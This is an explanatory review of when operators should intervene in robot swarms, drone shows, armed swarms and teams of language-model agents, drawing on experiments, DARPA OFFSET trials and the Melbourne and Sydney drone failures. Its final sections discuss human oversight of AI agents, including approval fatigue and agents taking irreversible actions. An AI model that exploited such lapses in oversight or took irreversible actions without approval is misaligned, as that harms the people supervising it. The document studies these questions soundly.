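Brown and colleagues also describe a case in which strong links between robots made the swarm harder for operators to control. People tried to reshape a ring of robots by placing special robots that attracted or repelled the others. They needed a surprisingly large number of these special robots, because the robots in the ring were responding to one another across it. The method worked better once each robot in the ring followed only the nearest one ahead.

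One answer to this argument is that most commands change slowly, and strong links help a swarm follow slow changes. An operator may hold a new heading for several minutes, for example. But whether a change counts as slow depends on the swarm. The leader analysis arranged its 2,048 agents in a ring, where influence travels slowly. If each agent took about two seconds to respond to its neighbours, even a leader that repeated its movements every 21 minutes would fall in the intermediate range, where too many links reduced the response.

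The steering results are a better argument for patience. In Brown and colleagues' linear fit, correcting a 10-degree error through 40 robots takes about 12 seconds, and correcting a 40-degree error takes about 17. Four small corrections would therefore take almost three times as long as one large one, so letting the error build up is more efficient if the mission can tolerate it.

One of their simulations even shows neglect benevolence. When a command steered the robots' headings to turn a flock into a ring, some robots circled in opposite directions for as long as the command lasted. The ring formed properly only after the command stopped.

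### One operator and several sub-swarms

Kolling and colleagues argue that the advantage of commanding every robot with one order shrinks when the operator divides the swarm, as most complex missions are likely to require. The operator's work grows in proportion to the number of sub-swarms, $k$, if they do not affect each other, and faster if they interfere. When the sub-swarms are independent, neglect tolerance and fan-out apply again, with each sub-swarm treated as one robot.

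Brown and colleagues tested this with 33 people, who each had to keep four flocks close to target headings that kept changing. They could see only one flock at a time. To predict how many flocks a person could manage, the researchers added the observation time $OT$, which the operator needs to work out what the flock is doing, to the usual formula:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT + OT} + 1$$

A flock counted as managed if its heading was within 5 degrees of the target for at least half the time.

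| Robots steered / visible in each flock | Target heading | Flocks predicted | Flocks managed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 20 | Changes slowly | 4 | 2.93 |
| 70 / 20 | Changes quickly | 2 | 1.72 |
| 40 / 2 | Changes slowly | 2 | 1.48 |
| 40 / 2 | Changes quickly | 1 | 0.51 |

The formula was too optimistic, but it correctly identified the easiest and hardest conditions. The flocks held together when nobody was steering them, yet they still drifted off course. With an allowed error of $e$ degrees and a fixed target, the time before the average error reached that limit was

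$$NT = \frac{\pi e^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$, which measures how fast the heading wanders, was 1.707. For an error of 5 degrees this gives 23 seconds. A flock can therefore be perfectly stable as a group and still need regular attention.

An operator with several sub-swarms may also be unable to act at the best moment. In the corridor example, if another sub-swarm will keep the operator busy until 1.5 minutes have passed, well after the best moment, it is better to send the command immediately than to wait. The swarm then arrives after 4.09 minutes instead of 4.37.

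The number of robots an operator watches can also change during a mission. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared during each clip. Participants had to name its colour, then rate their mental workload from 1 to 7.

In the first study, 16 people watched clips of swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the swarm stayed the same size or changed by two drones from one clip to the next. In the second, 18 people watched swarms of 8 to 24 drones, with changes of up to 16. The researchers compared each rating with ratings for a swarm of the same size when the previous clip had also shown a swarm of that size.

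People rated their workload the same or lower after small increases in swarm size, and the same or higher after small decreases, as if some of the effort from the larger swarm remained. These differences disappeared once the change reached eight drones. Accuracy showed no clear pattern after small changes, but it fell after increases of eight or more and improved after decreases of that size.

Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change resets the operator's mental state. They had predicted that larger changes would move workload further from the baseline, but the ratings showed the reverse. They report no significance tests for these comparisons. The effect of small changes may not involve leftover effort, because people giving repeated ratings may stay close to their last answer.

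The results favour early action in one respect. If an operator lets several problems build up and must then deal with them all at once, the sudden increase in drones to watch may make mistakes more likely. But participants only watched short clips and gave no commands, so the experiment did not test when to intervene.

Scarce attention can also be a reason to wait, since the operator can help one sub-swarm while another settles. Accepting less precision frees up more time. By the drift formula, allowing an error of 10 degrees instead of 5 lets the operator leave a flock alone for 92 seconds instead of 23. The operator should go first to the sub-swarm that is losing the most from delay, which may not be the one that looks most disordered.

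### Telling a settling swarm from a failing one

Shrinking disagreement does not prove that a swarm is healthy. In the line of four robots, the headings eventually converge both after a one-off compass error and when robot 1 is jammed. The table compares the two cases, in degrees. The weighted average counts each robot's heading once for itself and once for each of its neighbours.

| Round | One-off error: largest gap | One-off error: weighted average | Jammed robot: largest gap | Jammed robot: weighted average |
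|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 18 | 90 | 18 |
| 1 | 45 | 18 | 90 | 27 |
| 3 | 26 | 18 | 85 | 38 |
| 5 | 14 | 18 | 73 | 46 |
| 14 | 0.8 | 18 | 35 | 69 |

After the one-off error, the gap closes quickly and the weighted average stays at 18 degrees, whereas with the jammed robot the gap closes slowly and the average keeps moving. On a fixed network with two-way links, averaging cannot change this weighted average. If the average drifts when nobody has sent a command, either a robot is not following the rule or something outside the swarm is affecting the robots. Real swarms also have noise and changing links, so software would have to detect steady drift and ignore small jumps.

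The operator can also look for a robot that never responds to its neighbours. In a healthy swarm, a robot that is off course turns back towards the others' heading. After the first round, Robot 1 has turned halfway to north in the one-off case, but the jammed robot has not turned at all.

Kolling and colleagues describe a formal definition of a flock with three parts: how close the spacing is to a regular lattice, how well the velocities match, and whether the group is connected and cohesive. As a flock settles, its spacing should become more regular, its velocities should match more closely, and it should stay in one piece. If its connectivity keeps falling, the flock may split while the operator waits. In that case, tightening the spacing would be safer than ordering another turn.

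A group choosing a site is still settling if support is moving between sites and none is near the quorum. The operator should act if support for a poor site is approaching 30%, even though the group looks increasingly orderly.

Operators need time to read these signs. In the simulations by Brown and colleagues, estimating a flock's heading to within 5 degrees took 0.2 seconds with 20 of its 100 robots visible, but 7.2 seconds with only two visible. In that time, two diverging robots in the 2012 target search could have lost sight of each other. An operator who sees only a few robots may therefore have to act on a warning before being sure what it means.

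## What field trials and deployed drone swarms show

Most large groups of drones that fly outdoors follow a plan written before launch. An operator starts the plan, watches it and can stop it, but the drones don't have to agree on a common heading, so a badly timed command can't disrupt that agreement. Field experience is therefore more useful for understanding traffic jams, lost links and failures than for understanding how a swarm settles on a heading. It does include operators who normally waited for a problem to clear by itself, and one day when an operator didn't wait.

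### One commander and about a hundred vehicles

The most detailed field data on operators come from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. Its teams sent small drones and ground robots into army training towns to gather intelligence and find a target. Printed tags stood in for enemies and explosives, and Bluetooth signals for weapons.

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied the two people who took turns commanding one team's swarm at the final exercise in November 2021. On the main test days, the commander had 81 to 93 physical vehicles and at least 30 simulated ones, which took commands in the same way. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* tested whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles at the same exercise.

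Adams's team wrote a mission plan in advance and divided it into phases. The commander, who wore a virtual reality headset and could not see the real vehicles, triggered parts of the plan with signals. In a typical first phase, drones inspected buildings. A central program called the dispatcher picked the nearest vehicles with the right equipment, and each vehicle planned its own route. The commander could also order new tasks, recall vehicles or stop them. In Oregon State University's account of the trials, Adams compares the commander's role to a quarterback choosing a play and making minor adjustments.

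Shane Clark, who led the project at the contractor Raytheon BBN, says in Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* that the operator dealt with the swarm "as a collective, not as individuals". The operator could do this only while the automation worked. When the dispatcher might have launched physical drones instead of simulated ones near the ground crew, a commander had to pick vehicles one at a time. One commander told Adams and colleagues that this left them "stuck in the mud", with no attention left for higher-level tasks.

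This combined central planning with local decisions. People and the dispatcher decided where vehicles should go, but nobody coordinated all the routes, and traffic jams formed when many vehicles tried to leave the same small area.

### Waiting for a traffic jam to clear

On 16 November, the team placed 81 drones and 10 ground robots in the launch area and tried to send out as many as possible at once. Many blocked one another. A blocked drone hovers while it looks for another route. If it stays stuck, the commander can stop it and give it a new task, or "nudge" it, which makes it climb before it plans again.

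According to Adams and colleagues, the commander usually waits for the vehicles to resolve blockages themselves. That day, distinguished visitors were watching, and the commander stepped in earlier to get the swarm moving.

*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) compares the drones' blockages in the first hour of that shift with those in 20 simulated runs of the same plan, in which no commander intervened.

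| Length of blockage | Real shift | Simulation (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 195 | 203 |
| 30 seconds to a minute | 46 | 17 |
| Over a minute | Very few | Very few |

A commander who waited 30 seconds before nudging a stuck drone would have had to nudge only about a fifth as many. Hovering for 30 seconds uses 2.5% to 5% of a 10-to-20-minute flight, so waiting takes little flight time unless the same drone keeps getting stuck.

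Some of the real blockages may have ended because the commander intervened. Intervention can't explain why the simulated ones cleared at least as quickly. However, the simulation was easier because it had no mock enemies and nobody launched further tasks after the start. The simulation supports waiting briefly before trying to clear a blockage, but it doesn't show that the early commands on 16 November did any harm.

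The logs also don't show whether those commands helped. Most of the nudges, stops and new orders in the first part of the shift came between 5 and 15 minutes after the start. New blockages were much rarer during that time, and only one began between the tenth and fifteenth minutes. But mock enemies had also disabled many of the drones, which flew home, leaving fewer in the air to block one another. Blockages increased again after the fifteenth minute, when the commander sent the drones back out.

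Minutes with more commands tended to have more new blockages (r = 0.45). The commands may have caused blockages by launching more vehicles, or operators may have sent commands in response to blockages. In the simulation, nobody reacted to blockages and the correlation was almost the same, but all the commands came at the start, when the drones were taking off together.

No field study appears to have deliberately varied when operators send their commands. Brown and Adams did something similar in simulation before the exercise, launching the drones all at once or in waves 90 seconds apart. With the Fort Campbell layout, three waves produced significantly less total blocked time than one wave or six. The team could choose the number of waves before takeoff.

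### Workload when the network fails

Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. They also asked for ratings about every ten minutes. Only about 3% of the 12,181 usable estimates reached the overload threshold, and the researchers conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots.

This finding is less firm than the large number of estimates makes it look, because they came from two people who had both helped develop the system. The sensors also couldn't measure visual workload, which one commander considered the largest part of the job, so the researchers estimated it from a model of a person supervising a single drone.

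An average over many hours also hides the moments when intervention matters most. While the visitors watched on 16 November, 16% of the estimates indicated overload, compared with 5% for the rest of the shift. The longest unbroken overload in any shift lasted just over four minutes and came the next day, while the team was struggling with a failing radio network.

Later that day, in gusty winds, the commander launched a mission at 13:31, but the interface did not show the vehicles' positions. Drones of one older model began falling almost immediately, probably because of the wind. The commander could not send orders until the data returned, so intervention was impossible for about six minutes. The commander started recalling that model at 13:37.

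On another occasion, the position data lagged by at least 30 seconds. The commander kept assigning tasks and later described this as "flying blind". The lag was longer than the 20-second round-trip delay that reduced performance in the 2012 target search, and the operators had no predictive display designed for it.

### What a pilot can change during a light show

Drone light shows are centrally planned. At one in Melbourne in July 2023, a company launched 500 drones and lost 427 of them in a harbour. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), gives a second-by-second account.

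Before launch, the pilots loaded timed waypoints onto every drone, set the position and height of the show, and drew a boundary that the drones should not cross. They also had to decide whether the wind was acceptable. The drones could not sense one another, even though they could pass within about 1.5 metres, so they relied on accurate positions and timing to avoid collisions.

In flight, the pilot could tell one drone or all of them to hold position, land, or return to the launch site, though returning the whole fleet at once would probably have caused collisions. The pilot could also fly drones by hand or switch off their motors. A drone that crossed the boundary automatically turned back, and its motors shut down automatically if it stayed outside.

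| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot starts a ten-second launch countdown |
| About 18:30:40 | The control computer shows errors for 45 drones |
| About 18:31:10 | Another 78 drones are out of position |
| 18:31:11 | The fleet starts moving towards the show area |
| 18:31:43 | A hold command fails because the pilot has not selected any drones |
| 18:31:48 | A second hold command reaches every connected drone |
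| 18:32:30–18:32:50 | The computer loses contact with almost 400 drones |

The wind exceeded the drones' limit soon after launch and was more than twice that limit in the show area. The control software displayed the wind speed but gave no alarm, and the pilot didn't know about the display. The pilot later told investigators that they would probably have stopped the show when the wind reached the limit if they had seen the display.

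Under the instructions for position errors, pilots were to monitor a drone that was out of place and recall it only if it kept moving further away. That is sensible for one drone in a gust. But when about a quarter of the fleet goes out of position within a minute, the errors probably have a common cause, and watching each drone separately can delay the response to it.

The first attempt to hold the fleet came about a minute after the first errors. An earlier command could have kept the drones near the launch site, where the wind was weaker. It might not have saved them all, because a drone also has to overcome the wind to hold its position. But waiting was unlikely to help, since the drones were not adjusting to one another and the wind was stronger where they were going.

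After the successful hold command, the pilot had 42 seconds before contact with most of the fleet began to fail. When it did, many drones were holding position, some were returning and others were landing where they were. The pilot could no longer change what the disconnected drones did.

The company has since added test flights with single drones to measure the wind. It has also added several points in the launch sequence where the crew must decide whether to continue, so they can stop while most of the fleet is still safe. The ATSB recommended that the manufacturer add an alarm for excessive wind.

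### The Sydney failure of 2026

On 25 May 2026, around 1,000 drones took off for a show at the Vivid Sydney festival. The Nightly's *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* (2026) reports that 83 crashed into the harbour and six landed on nearby ground and structures, including a bridge. Nobody was hurt, according to the ATSB's investigation page (2026). The ATSB expected to finish its report in the last quarter of the year. The explanation that follows comes from the operating company.

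The company, Skymagic, blamed "an unforeseen change in the radio frequency environment" after take-off, according to Boing Boing's *Vivid Sydney's drone show became a drone rainstorm*. It told LBC (2026) that some drones had made failsafe landings because of "compromised positional accuracy".

The Melbourne fleet shows how a radio problem could have this effect. Satellite positioning alone was accurate only to within several metres, so a ground station sent corrections over a local network that reduced the error to centimetres. If the Sydney drones used a similar system, interference could have left them unable to determine their positions accurately while their motors and programs still worked.

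The automatic safeguards landed the affected drones. The pilots stopped the show, held the remaining drones in place and brought the unaffected ones back. In *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026), Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts point out that responsibility for handling an emergency shifts from the pilot to the aircraft when the aircraft is autonomous. The aircraft then has to choose where to land, and the nearest place may not be the safest.

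Sydney lost about 9% of its drones and Melbourne lost 85%, but the difference doesn't show that the Sydney pilots timed their commands better. Strong wind affected the whole Melbourne fleet, while the Sydney problem reportedly affected only some drones. To judge the pilots' timing, investigators would need to know when the first errors appeared and when each command arrived.

Neither accident provides much evidence about emergent behaviour, because each drone in a choreographed show follows its own waypoints whatever its neighbours do. If 89 drones drop out, the others carry on along the same paths unless something hits them. In a flock, neighbours would respond to the failing drones' movements, and the whole group might turn, stretch or split. An operator might then have reason to let the flock recover before giving it a new heading, whereas holding a choreographed fleet in place does not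 interrupt any such recovery.

### Cancelling an attack by an armed swarm

An operator of an armed swarm may need to stop an attack before the swarm has settled. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The protocol binds the states that have joined it, and the United States has not.

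US policy, set out in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (reissued in January 2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve every target. It has a separate category for operator-supervised weapons, which let a person intervene and end an attack before it causes unacceptable damage, but it does not require every autonomous weapon to be operator-supervised.

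The directive also says that a weapon should complete its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it should stop or request further input. People can therefore exercise some of their judgement before launch by limiting where and how long a swarm may attack.

Suppose a swarm is 600 metres from a target and approaching at 20 metres per second, so it will arrive in 30 seconds. Its operator now learns that civilians are present. If the command takes 5 seconds to reach the first drone and another 6 to spread by flooding, as in the earlier line of four robots, the operator has 19 seconds to send it. An operator who waited 28 seconds for the swarm to agree on a heading would send the command too late. If the command spread only by consensus, the last robot in that line could take almost two minutes to get close to the new heading, so even an immediate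 order would fail.

A cancellation should therefore not depend on the swarm reaching agreement. Each drone could obey a stop command directly, even if this scattered the group. Neglect benevolence doesn't justify a delay here, because stopping the attack in time matters much more than having a tidy formation afterwards. The operator can let the swarm settle once the attack has stopped.

OFFSET's network failures and the Melbourne accident show how suddenly an operator can lose the ability to intervene, though OFFSET did not test this with real weapons. Designers of an armed swarm have to decide in advance what the drones do when the link fails. If the drones continue the attack, an operator who waited for better information may be unable to cancel it. Having them abort avoids that risk but lets an enemy stop the attack by jamming the link.

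## Evidence from teams of language-model agents

People also supervise teams of software agents built on language models, AI systems that write text and code. Each agent has a role, instructions and tools such as a web browser. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft prototype with a common design, in which a lead agent, the orchestrator, writes a plan and assigns the steps to agents that browse the web, write code or handle files. It can also assign steps to the user. The agents share a workspace. Agent teams in Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic, are organized more loosely. Their members can take jobs from a shared task list and message one another directly, according to the company's documentation.

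A team with an orchestrator has a central plan, so it is not strictly a swarm. But its members still respond to one another's work and may need time to settle on an answer, a plan, or a stable division of work.

### How long agreement takes

Researchers usually measure settling in rounds, in which every agent reads the others' answers and may change its own. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) reports that agents converged in 2.0 to 2.3 rounds on school mathematics and general knowledge questions, and in 4.1 rounds on competition mathematics. In a pilot with 50 difficult science questions, *When Order Matters* (2026) found that agreement among three agents and the accuracy of their majority answer both rose until about the fourth round, then levelled off. An operator who stopped the discussion after one round would have missed most of that improvement. This resembles neglect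 benevolence, although nobody in the pilot interrupted the agents.

Larger groups may not reach agreement at all. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked agents to agree on a number when none preferred any particular value. Agreement was unreliable even when no agent was trying to disrupt it, and became less reliable as the group grew. Most failures were stalls or timeouts. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), groups of agents forming shared conventions typically had three or fewer conventions left after about 200 rounds, but only a minority of groups reached a single convention in the period measured. Some groups in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) did not reach consensus within the limit of 10,000 rounds.

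*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) found that disagreement between agents shrank exponentially, and that the time it took to halve depended on an eigenvalue of the network, much as it does for robots. But biases from the agents' training, which varied by topic, also strongly influenced their final opinions, so they were not simply averaging their neighbours' opinions. The linear theory lets an operator calculate the best moment to intervene in some robot swarms, but this isn't possible for a team of language-model agents working on a new task, because no known equation gives its settling time.

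It may be easier to predict what a group will choose than when it will choose. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) had agents choose between two words. Above a certain group size, every simulation with a given model and word pair converged on the same word, so an operator who wanted the other word would gain nothing by waiting.

### Whether more discussion corrects a wrong answer

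In the logic problems of *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that started in a correct majority finished with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Agents rarely overturned an incorrect majority, but these reversals contributed the most to final accuracy. More discussion therefore mostly preserves the majority's first answer, right or wrong. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a majority vote before any discussion accounts for much of the improvement credited to debate.

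Discussion can also make answers worse. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and that this continued in later rounds. This can happen even when agents don't persuade one another. In one part of *Silent Dissent* (2026), 648 agents were right after the first round of discussion, but 414 of them then switched to an answer no other agent had given, and only two adopted another agent's answer. The study could not explain the switches.

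It also found that agents that gave in to a majority still represented their original premise internally. An operator who sees unanimous agreement may therefore be missing information that contradicts it. A few rounds of discussion seem reasonable for a hard question, but after that the operator should check the answer directly, because further agreement is little evidence that it is right.

### Where failed runs go wrong

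*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, experts marked the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. The three experts spent a total of 84 hours on this, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels.

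*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares where these errors fall with the results from other collections of runs.

| Runs | Average position of decisive error |
|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically assembled teams | 37% of the way through |
| Who&When, hand-designed team | 46% |
| Airline tasks, 70B model | 84% |
| Airline tasks, 8B model | 98% |
| Retail tasks, 8B model | 100% |

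*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) also found that critical errors in long runs often came midway or later. A rule to check the team a third of the way through would therefore work for some systems but miss most of the errors in others.

These labels don't show how long an operator can safely wait. Zhang and colleagues marked the first point at which a correction would have saved the run, but a later correction might have saved it too. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a more helpful definition for their 220 failures, marking the point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent makes a mistake and the agent responsible for checking it misses it, the decisive step is the failed check. An operator could therefore leave a mistake to the checking agent and step in only if the check misses it.

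In two of the three systems that Chen and colleagues studied, the decisive steps were concentrated early in the run. This favours checking the plan early, but early errors can also be the hardest to find. In one of these two systems, a hand-designed team called Magentic-One, software identified the decisive step in 8% of cases when it fell in the first third of the run and 52% when it fell in the last third. The software had the complete record of the failed run and the correct answer, neither of which would be available to someone watching a live run.

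Both datasets contain only failures, so they can't show how often a team made a similar mistake and corrected it without help. An operator would need to know this to judge whether waiting is worth the risk.

### Experiments on when to give input

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, came closest to a controlled test of timing. They removed a necessary detail from the instructions for each of 84 tasks, then supplied it in a scripted message 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the expected run. They tested every task at each of these points and without the message, for a total of more than 6,000 runs. Each run used a single agent. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

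| Missing detail | No message | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tool-use tasks | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% |
| Data source, short tool-use tasks | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% |
| Goal, code repair | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% |
| Data source, code repair | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% |

According to the paper's abstract, any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. The code-repair results contradict this, since even the latest messages helped. In the tool-use tasks, the apparent harm from late messages amounts to about two cases out of 28, which could easily be chance.

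The steep early fall for goals also needs to be interpreted with some care, because the tool-use tasks took 6 to 20 actions. A message at the 10% point arrived around the first or second action, which is almost the same as putting the goal in the original instructions.

Waiting brought no clear benefit in this experiment, but the design made a benefit unlikely. The messages were always correct and supplied something the agent lacked. Each agent also worked alone, so no group needed time to settle.

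*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) varied the stage at which real people took part, but not the exact moment they intervened. It assigned 248 people to edit an agent's plan, supervise its execution, do both or do neither on six everyday tasks. When the plan was perfect, editing lowered its average quality from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale. On one flawed plan, editing raised the score from 2.0 to about 2.4.

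In a travel task, the plan was correct but the agent often chose the wrong itinerary while carrying it out. Human supervision of the execution raised the success rate from about 5% to more than 20%. People helped most when they intervened at the stage where the fault occurred, and intervening early could damage correct work. The experiment used one agent built on GPT-3.5, which was already old at the time, so current agents may make different mistakes.

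The agents can also decide when to ask for help. Magentic-UI's orchestrator is instructed to ask the user only after the other agents have failed. In a test on 162 questions, adding a simulated user with extra information raised accuracy from 30.3% to 51.9%. The agents asked this user for help in 10% of tasks, but the user also supplied the final answer in 18%. Much of the gain could have come from those answers rather than well-timed advice.

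If another language model decides when to intervene, it may intervene too much. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), most models that supervised another model's reasoning stepped in about 90% of the time, even when the other model would have reached the right answer alone. They stepped in 18% of the way through on average, earlier than human supervisors did.

No study appears to have randomly assigned the moment at which a real person intervenes in a team of language-model agents.

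### What people do in practice

The best records of real use are mostly of people working with a single agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code. A turn is the time the agent works before it stops or the user interrupts it.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
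| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic attributes the rise in interruptions to new users approving actions one by one, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing one, but once they switch off approvals they have to interrupt it. The rise may therefore reflect a different way of stopping the agent rather than a better sense of when to do it. The study does not report how far into a turn people interrupted or whether the work turned out better.

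In 32% of interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or a correction. Waiting won't help if the agent has no way to find the missing context. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users were changing the requirements in only 5%.

Experts also let agents do more between instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that each instruction led to about 12 actions when the user was an expert in the task and 5 when the user was a novice. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of the experts' and 4% of the novices' ended in verified success. But experts probably also write clearer instructions and recognise errors sooner, so their success, as in the robot clustering experiment, may have had little to do with waiting to intervene.

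Operators sometimes intervene to refine a request rather than to correct an agent. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 11,579 coding sessions in which developers rarely specified the whole task at the start and refined their requests as they went. Counting every new message as a sign of trouble would overstate how often agents need correction.

### An illustration with coding agents

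Suppose four agents are building an online shop. At minute 5, two of them disagree about whether the database stores prices in dollars or cents. A test fails, they check the database, and by minute 12 they agree. In a second team, the lead agent wrongly assumes at minute 5 that the prices include tax. The others accept this and write tests based on it.

| | Temporary disagreement | Shared false assumption |
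|---|---|---|
| What the operator sees at minute 10 | Conflicting messages and a failed test | Agreement and passing tests |
| Where the right answer is | In the team's own files | With the operator |
| If the operator waits until minute 15 | The problem has gone | Four agents have built on the error for ten minutes |
| If the operator steps in at minute 10 | The message may disrupt a repair in progress | The team has less to redo |

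Whether to intervene depends on whether the agents have the information they need to correct the problem and are using it, so the operator should leave alone the team that looks worse at minute 10. The operator might give the first team until minute 20 and then ask what is holding it up. A long run is some evidence of trouble. When Magentic-UI's browsing agent worked on website tasks, the median time was 114 seconds for successes and 237 for failures. But successes outnumbered failures by more than four to one, so a slow run could still succeed.

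To find the second team's error, the operator could pause the agents and ask them to list their assumptions. If this takes three minutes, the four agents lose 12 minutes of work in total. If one check in ten finds a serious error, they lose 120 minutes of work for each error found, so the check has to catch it at least 30 minutes sooner than the operator otherwise would. One check soon after planning could easily do that, but checking every five minutes probably would not.

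### Pausing, copying and rolling back

A paused software agent loses little except time, whereas a hovering drone uses up its battery while the operator thinks. Operators can also save a software team's state and return to it later, so they don't have to find the best moment to intervene, as long as they discover the error while they can still undo its effects.

Users seem to want to be able to go back and correct agents' earlier steps. In a study of Magentic-UI, 12 people supervised three tasks at once, and four of them asked to be able to change a completed step and rerun the task from there, especially to fix errors that had occurred while they weren't watching. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool that lets developers return to an earlier message between agents, edit it and continue from that point. In the first part of its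 user study, six people compared the tool with a version that could not go back. Neither study measured how long people could delay a correction before going back stopped being worthwhile.

If the shop's operator discovers the tax error at minute 65 and returns the team to minute 5, the agents lose 240 minutes of combined work, including work unrelated to tax. The second attempt may also introduce new errors, because language models can respond differently each time. The operator also has to identify the right step to return to, which is difficult even for experts reading complete records.

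Copying the team avoids some of this. The operator can correct the copy while the original continues, then keep whichever does better. This is useful when the operator can't tell whether a disagreement will resolve itself, but it roughly doubles the computation required, and the two teams must not both act on the outside world.

Neither method can recall an email or reverse every payment. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions by agents using its models were irreversible. If each action had the same independent chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. Irreversible actions are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so many runs would have none and others several.

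Magentic-UI involves the user based on the type of action an agent is about to take, rather than at set times. Its designers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system requests approval before any action that is always irreversible, and a language model decides whether approval is needed for those that are possibly irreversible. The user can leave the agents alone between requests.

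This works only if people read the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approved 97% of requests. Most were probably for harmless actions, so the figure doesn't show how many dangerous ones people missed. But half the participants in the Magentic-UI study thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, and people could get used to approving requests like that without reading them. The shop's operator would do better to approve one important step, such as sending the first invoices. If the team plans to send them at minute 50, the tax error has to be found by then, even if the operator could easily roll back the code.
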